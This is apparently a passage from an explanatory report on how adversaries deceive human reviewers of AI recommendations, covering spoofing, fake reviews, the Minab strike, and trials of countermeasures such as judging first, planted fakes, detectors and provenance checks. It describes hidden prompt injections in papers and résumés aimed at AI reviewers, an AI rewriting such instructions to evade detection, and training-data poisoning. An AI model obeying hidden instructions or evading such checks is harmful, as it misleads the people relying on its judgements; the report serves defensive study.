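Spoofing also affects aircraft. OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in international flight operations, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 by August. Some crews received false warnings to pull up because their instruments wrongly placed the aircraft close to the ground. A pilot at cruising height can easily dismiss such a warning, but repeated false alarms could slow the pilot's reaction to a real one.

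These incidents show that spoofing deceives receivers and, in turn, the charts and warning systems that use their data. They are weaker evidence about AI recommendations because the published accounts do not describe a person approving a candidate that an AI system had ranked using a false track.

### Fake reviews, hidden prompts and résumés

Outside researchers have measured how long fake reviews stay on Amazon. In a study published in 2022, Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed private Facebook groups where sellers recruited people to write fake Amazon reviews, and identified about 1,500 products promoted this way. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but on average more than 100 days after they appeared. At that speed, a seller who buys five fake reviews a week would have about 70 online at any time, even if Amazon eventually removed every one.

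Ratings and sales rose soon after sellers bought reviews, so a seller could make money long before the reviews were deleted. When sellers stopped buying them, average ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, which suggests that many customers had bought products they didn't like. Amazon says it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. This total leaves out the fakes that got through, and it may include honest reviews that Amazon blocked by mistake.

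In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found the best-known examples of hidden prompts in scientific papers, in 17 papers on a public preprint site with authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Nikkei's search showed that authors had tried this, but not that any paper received a better score as a result. The experiments described earlier tested that effect.

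ICML, a major machine-learning conference, later used the same trick on its reviewers. It added hidden text to the papers submitted for 2026, instructing language models to include certain phrases in their reviews. ICML caught several hundred reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected nearly 500 papers connected to them. Reviewers who wrote their own reviews would not have included the phrases, but neither would those who used AI and noticed the hidden text, so the method mainly caught careless users.

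Greenhouse, which makes hiring software, estimated in 2025 that about 1% of résumés contained hidden text, the same share as in the study described earlier. The staffing company ManpowerGroup found it in about 10% of the résumés it scanned with AI. The rates may differ because the companies had different applicants or counted different things. None of these figures measures how many applicants got an interview because of the text.

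| Deception | Who discovered it | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Amazon reviews | Researchers | Sellers' recruitment posts on Facebook |
| Hidden prompts in 17 papers | Journalists | Text that was invisible on the page |
| Hidden text in résumés | Researchers and hiring companies | Differences between the extracted text and the visible page |
| Ships at airports or on land | A maritime data company | Positions that were impossible for a ship |

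Most of these discoveries depended on information that an ordinary reviewer doesn't see. A shopper, for example, reads the review but not the Facebook group. These cases may therefore make deception look easier to find than it is for someone who has to approve a product or applicant.

### Undiscovered deceptions and errors without an enemy

The public record contains mostly deceptions that somebody discovered. If an army struck 200 supposed launchers, 60 of them decoys, and later identified only six of the decoys from their wreckage, its records would put the share of decoys at 3% instead of the true 30%. The army would count the other 54 as destroyed launchers, and the reviewers who approved those strikes would appear to have done well. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards.

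The deceiver may know more about whether a deception worked. Metinvest, for example, can count its destroyed dummies. But deceivers also have reasons to publicise their successes, or to hide them so that the enemy keeps firing at decoys.

The opposite mistake is to blame every bad strike on enemy deception. On the first day of the Iran war, American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 deaths, including 120 children. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, puts the toll at 175 or more and reports a preliminary American finding of a "targeting error". None of the published explanations involves Iranian deception.

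The problem seems to have been old data. The school was once inside the perimeter of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, but a wall went up between them some time from 2013 to 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, described in Air Force Times. An American analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst's note went unread because the military's computer systems were not connected.

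The people choosing targets had also received warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated alerts from their target-development software to re-verify old intelligence. If this is right, better detection would not have prevented the strike, because the software had already flagged the weak evidence and officials went ahead anyway.

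It is still unclear how much AI contributed. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI or other software was to blame. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that in September Bloomberg listed overreliance on AI, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts among the causes. Investigators had submitted their findings to the responsible command in April, Egypt Independent reports, but by late November the Pentagon had not released them. The public therefore can't tell whether Maven proposed the school as a target, or how long anyone reviewed it.

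A reviewer looking for decoys would have found nothing wrong at Minab, since the building was real and the picture was probably authentic. Checking a recent image or an independent source, such as the school's own website, could have helped. The same check would be useful against an enemy who planted false records.

An earlier strike is even harder to classify. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, during which Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and badly injured a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was right, the commander approved a strike on civilians even though nobody had disguised them as fighters,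 and a search of the records for enemy deception would miss the case.

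## Trials of measures that help reviewers

In most deployed systems, the reviewer sees the machine's recommendation first, then checks it against evidence the same machine selected. Designers can change the order or the evidence. They can also plant known fakes in the queue, add a detector that flags suspect items, or record where each item came from. Researchers have tested several of these measures on people, but rarely with an adversary trying to defeat them.

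### Judging before seeing the advice

An officer who writes down "balloon" before seeing the software's answer, "launcher", can compare the two judgements, while one who sees "launcher" first may look mainly for a cab and wheels. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that recommendations made people more inclined to say yes but no better at telling cases apart.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI system's assessment. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system gave the right assessment in the first two cases and, by design, the wrong one in the last. About half of the participants judged each case before they saw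 the assessment, and the rest judged it afterwards.

In the last case, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. Most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answers. At that step, 43% of them were right, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that chance could explain. By the end of a second experiment, with 260 people and clearer cases, about 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others had got all three misleading cases right.

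The wrong advice mostly created doubt, and few people adopted the AI's answer outright. The published figures imply that, of the 74 people who judged first, 32 ended with the right answer, 10 with the AI's answer and 32 with "medium". Doubt could help if it meant the officer had to order another check, but not if the officer approved the strike to be safe.

Physicians seem to benefit more from judging first. In an experiment described in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, they were most accurate, and better at telling right advice from wrong, when the advice came after their own diagnosis. This may be because they had more knowledge to defend their first answer than people reading about a crime for the first time.

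However, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found no clear benefit from having clinicians answer before they saw the AI's answer. They had 70 American clinicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 82% when they answered first and 85% when the AI did, compared with 75% without AI. The overall difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but clinicians who saw the AI's answer first did about nine points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions, clinicians took 723 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did.

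In the trial, the AI was supposed to list its diagnoses independently. But in a sample of cases where the clinician went first, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI had seen the clinician's answer and apparently drew on it, so its agreement was weak confirmation. To keep the two judgements independent, a designer has to hide the clinician's answer from the AI and the AI's answer from the clinician.

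Hospitals don't always keep the AI's result from radiologists until they have looked at the images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who could see the AI's "normal" tag in their case lists before they opened the images. Some read the "normal" cases together in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest.

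The benefits of advice also depend on how often it is right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw the AI's answer. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones. When they switched to the AI's diagnosis, they were right 96% of the time. An adversary would try to place deceptive cases among the other 4%.

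### Adding a second person

An organisation can have a person and a machine judge each case separately and send disagreements to a second person, instead of asking one person to weigh the machine's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods by recombining more than 41,000 decisions from 10 existing datasets. Separate judgement was right more often in every dataset, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person had to settle between 22% and 49% of cases.

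When the AI was wrong, the method was 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. People who chose correctly before seeing wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time. The second person, who judged without seeing the advice, rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, perhaps because cases that mislead a good AI are often hard for people too. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes the same point about correlated error.

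Berger and colleagues' AI systems were right 77% of the time, so the method's gains outweighed its losses. Based on their averages, the method would no longer beat ordinary advice if the AI were wrong in more than about 47% of cases. An adversary doesn't need to raise the overall error rate that high, because the AI is already wrong about every decoy it lists.

The earlier list of 60 decoys and 810 launchers shows the trade-off. Suppose two ordinary reviewers each reject 45% of the decoys and 7.6% of the launchers, and their errors are independent. The table compares three rules.

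| Rule | Decoys rejected | Launchers rejected | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 27 | 62 | 870 |
| A second reviewer must confirm each rejection | 12 | 5 | 959 |
| Two reviewers see everything and either can reject | 42 | 118 | 1,740 |

The second rule is the one Berger and colleagues tested, applied to a list on which the machine has labeled every item a launcher. It reduces wrongful rejections of real launchers but lets 15 more decoys through. An army that mainly fears striking the wrong object should prefer the third rule, although it takes twice as long.

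A second reader may also treat a machine's opinion more critically than a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. But final accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

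*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends two cheaper measures: asking reviewers for a written reason when they agree as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of agreements. The first would remove the incentive to agree that reviewers have when only disagreeing takes extra work. The second would find errors that nobody disputed, but only if the auditors had better evidence than the reviewer.

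### Evidence the adversary did not control

A reviewer can ask for a reading from another sensor, an image from last month or a direct check by someone near the site. The adversary then has to falsify a second source. Preferably, the reviewer chooses that source after the adversary has set up the deception. In the earlier tests, AI research agents detected most false datasets when they had to compare them with related data, and radiologists found fake images more easily when they saw them beside a matching real image.

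*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested what happens when an AI that uses several kinds of data breaks its advice down by kind. People who saw the breakdown agreed with the AI more often but were no better at telling right advice from wrong. For each percentage point they gained in following right advice, they lost 0.88 points in overriding wrong advice.

Across the experiment, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of these overrides rejected correct advice. If the AI was right three quarters of the time, as the analysis implies, people overrode about 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its correct advice. The displays divided the same AI's opinion into more parts. An officer who sees separate camera and radar scores could have the same problem, unless they can examine the underlying readings or know what a conflict between them means.

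A real second source can help far more. In the earlier example, one ordinary reviewer approves 33 decoys and 748 launchers. Suppose a heat sensor then rejects 80% of these decoys and, because some engines are cold, 5% of the launchers. That leaves 7 decoys and 711 launchers, so decoys fall from 4.2% of approvals to 0.9%. At one minute each, the 781 checks take 13 hours. If the enemy learns of the sensor and puts a heater in every decoy, all 33 may pass, while the sensor still rejects the 37 launchers with cold engines. Varying the check and keeping the choice secret therefore help.

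### Planting known fakes

Because real threats are rare in baggage screening, threat image projection software inserts pictures of guns or bombs into the X-rays of some ordinary bags. After the screener reports the threat or passes the bag, a message reveals that the image was a test and whether the screener caught it. Supervisors can measure detection during normal work, and screeners see threats often enough to keep looking for them.

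Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported laboratory support for this idea in 2007. Short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a better decision threshold when targets became rare again. The effect of urging people to be careful is less likely to last, because they soon learn from daily experience that almost everything is genuine.

Planted fakes can also make reviewers too suspicious. In the earlier example with ten fakes among 10,000 items, an ordinary reviewer using the best criterion catches one or two fakes and wrongly rejects about 80 genuine items. If 40 planted fakes are added and the reviewer treats them as seriously as real ones, the reviewer should adopt a looser standard for calling something fake, and would then catch five or six of the ten real fakes but reject about 1,200 genuine items. This result is worse if, as in that example, approving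 a fake is 100 times as bad as rejecting a genuine item. Planting therefore suits workplaces where reviewers have become less suspicious than the risks justify, and supervisors should count the extra false alarms.

The decoys that testers insert in the officer's list should be ones the software has actually mistaken for launchers, because crude decoys would make the officer's task easier than the real one. The system must also stop a planted decoy from reaching a missile crew if the officer approves it.

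In *DASH*, Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ran a computer simulation of a surveillance team made up of robot vehicles, an AI system and a human analyst. A command centre tests the members by planting "bait tasks" with known answers, such as images that someone has already checked. If a member fails, the centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the AI or replaces the analyst. The paper gives mission success as about 80% under heavy attack in its abstract, about 70% at the highest attack rate in its results section and about 60% in its conclusion. The unprotected team's success rate fell below 10%.

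These figures follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of people. Wan and colleagues assumed that attacks succeed 30% of the time against a vehicle, 10% against the AI and 5% against the analyst. Their "compromised" analyst is someone the enemy has manipulated or bribed, so the simulation provides little evidence of how an honest analyst would respond to a good decoy.

The trust score that triggers many of the tests has a further weakness. For a member who has completed *n* tasks and agreed with the consensus on *c* of them, it is

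trust = (*c* + 10)/(*n* + 10) × e^(−0.001*t*)

where *t* is time. A test follows when trust falls below 0.3. If *t* counts tasks, an analyst who contradicted the others every time would need more than 20 tasks to get there. An analyst who alone recognised a decoy would also lose trust for being right, although passing a test would restore it.

### Flags from an automatic detector

A detector can direct a reviewer's attention to the few items most likely to be false. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) tested this in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, using clips from the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants talk briefly, then each secretly chooses to split a prize or steal it. Contestants almost always say they will split, but 46% steal. In a first experiment, viewers predicted the choice correctly 53.5% of the time. An algorithm that used features such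 as facial expressions, voice, words and age was right 65.6% of the time.

In the main experiment, 597 people watched the same 20 clips. Some saw no flags. The others saw flags on four of the clips, either before or after watching each one. Each flag marked a player as very likely to steal or very likely to split, and three of every four flags were right.

| Correct predictions | No flags | Flag before the clip | Flag after the clip |
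|---|---|---|---|
| Clips flagged as likely to steal | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Clips flagged as likely to split | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Clips without a flag | 55.0% | 58.1% | 55.6% |
| All clips | 54.4% | 59.2% | 55.4% |

The no-flags column gives results for the same clips without their flags. The last row overstates the benefit of early flags, because people who saw them also did three points better on unflagged clips, a difference Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute to chance. Adjusted for this, early flags raised accuracy by roughly ten points on flagged clips and about two points over all clips, since only one clip in five had a flag.

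Late flags had little effect because many people stayed with their own opinion. People spent about as long on each clip with early flags (36.5 seconds) as with late ones (38.2 seconds), so those who saw the flag first had not simply stopped watching. The study does not report viewers' accuracy separately for wrong flags. But viewers did not know how accurate the algorithm was, so a wrong early flag probably influenced them about as much as a right one. Showing a flag early makes a good detector more useful, but also gives more influence to an adversary who can trigger or suppress the flag.

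*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) measured the harm from false flags by having nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group provided only 30 readings per condition, but the drop among inexperienced readers is large.

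In *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More Than Their Peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) asked students to estimate how much of a news article was written by a person and how much by an AI. The students gave ChatGPT's estimate more weight than another student's, and their own estimates improved mainly when they relied on good advice. The paper also reviews cases in which commercial detectors labelled human writing, including the US Constitution, as AI-generated, and cases in which paraphrased text evaded detection.

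Reviewers can also help correct the detector. In the experiment with bots on a test social network, La Gatta and colleagues gave more weight to reports from participants who had been accurate. The share of accused accounts that were bots rose from 57.5% to 67.2%, while the share of bots caught stayed near 52%. To identify accurate reporters, a platform would need some accounts that it already knows are bots or real users, and it could plant accounts for this purpose.

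The best combination of retrained detectors caught 67.5% of the bots with or without human reports. Adding the reports raised the share of accused accounts that were bots from 83% to 87%, so the reports mainly reduced false alarms. About half of the accounts in this comparison were bots. If only one account in 100 were a bot, about 6% of accused accounts would be bots at the same error rates.

Retraining the detectors each day on people's reports improved one detector's score by up to 20%, though it made some results worse. The bots did not retrain against the combined system, so the trial only partly tested that system against an adversary that adapts.

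### Checking where an item came from

Provenance checks are used to find out who produced an item and whether anyone has changed it since. A camera, for example, can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the whole image file and sign it with a secret key. The recipient then uses a matching public key to check that the signature fits the file. Changing even one pixel almost certainly changes the hash. If a hospital's scanner signed its images this way and an intruder later added a tumour, the signature check would fail even if nobody noticed anything odd in the picture.

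Europe's Galileo navigation satellites protect their messages in a similar way, by adding codes that depend on keys they reveal only later. An attacker cannot prepare a valid false message in advance, but can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. Receivers therefore also have to check the signals' timing and direction.

Developers can log the source and hash of every training document. If they later find a poisoned document, they can use the log to find others from the same source and identify the models trained on them. The log cannot show whether a document was already poisoned when it arrived, so it would have recorded the 250 poisoned documents in the earlier experiment just like the others.

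None of these checks can expose an inflatable launcher, because a signed photograph of a decoy is still an authentic photograph. A "verified" label could make matters worse if the officer takes it to mean that the launcher is real. The label should state what the system has verified, for example that the image has not changed since a named camera took it.

Missing signatures also cause false alarms. If 15% of genuine images come from older cameras or have lost their signatures in editing, a rule that rejects unsigned images would wrongly reject that 15%, about twice the ordinary reviewer's false-alarm rate. Attackers can also get a fake image signed by stealing a key or by photographing the image on a screen with a signing camera.

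### Matching the remedy to the attack

A defence that stops one attack may do nothing against another. The last column of the table shows whether the attackers in these trials changed their methods to defeat the defence.

| Attack | Most suitable remedy | What can still get through | Tested against an adaptive adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical decoy | Another sensor or a direct check | A decoy that also deceives the second source | No |
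| Patch that looks like a launcher only to software | Judging the original image first | A pattern that also fools people | No |
| Spoofed position | Authenticated signals and a radar or camera fix | Genuine signals replayed with a delay | No |
| Altered medical scan | Signature from the scanner | Tampering before the scanner signs | No |
| Bots | Detector combined with users' reports | Bots that nobody reports | Partly; the bots had trained against one detector |
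| Instructions hidden in a paper | Search for instructions before scoring | Instructions written to look ordinary | Yes; detection fell from 99 to 24 in 100 |
| False dataset | Comparison with related data | Several planted datasets that agree | No |

The attack on AI peer reviewers gives the clearest reason to suspect that the other measures may fail once an adversary adapts to them. The search for hidden instructions seemed almost perfect until an AI rewrote the instructions to evade it. A heat sensor might likewise do well in its first trial, then fail once the enemy puts heaters in its decoys. To find out, testers would have to tell a red team which measure the reviewers use, let it prepare new decoys, and then measure detection and false alarms again.
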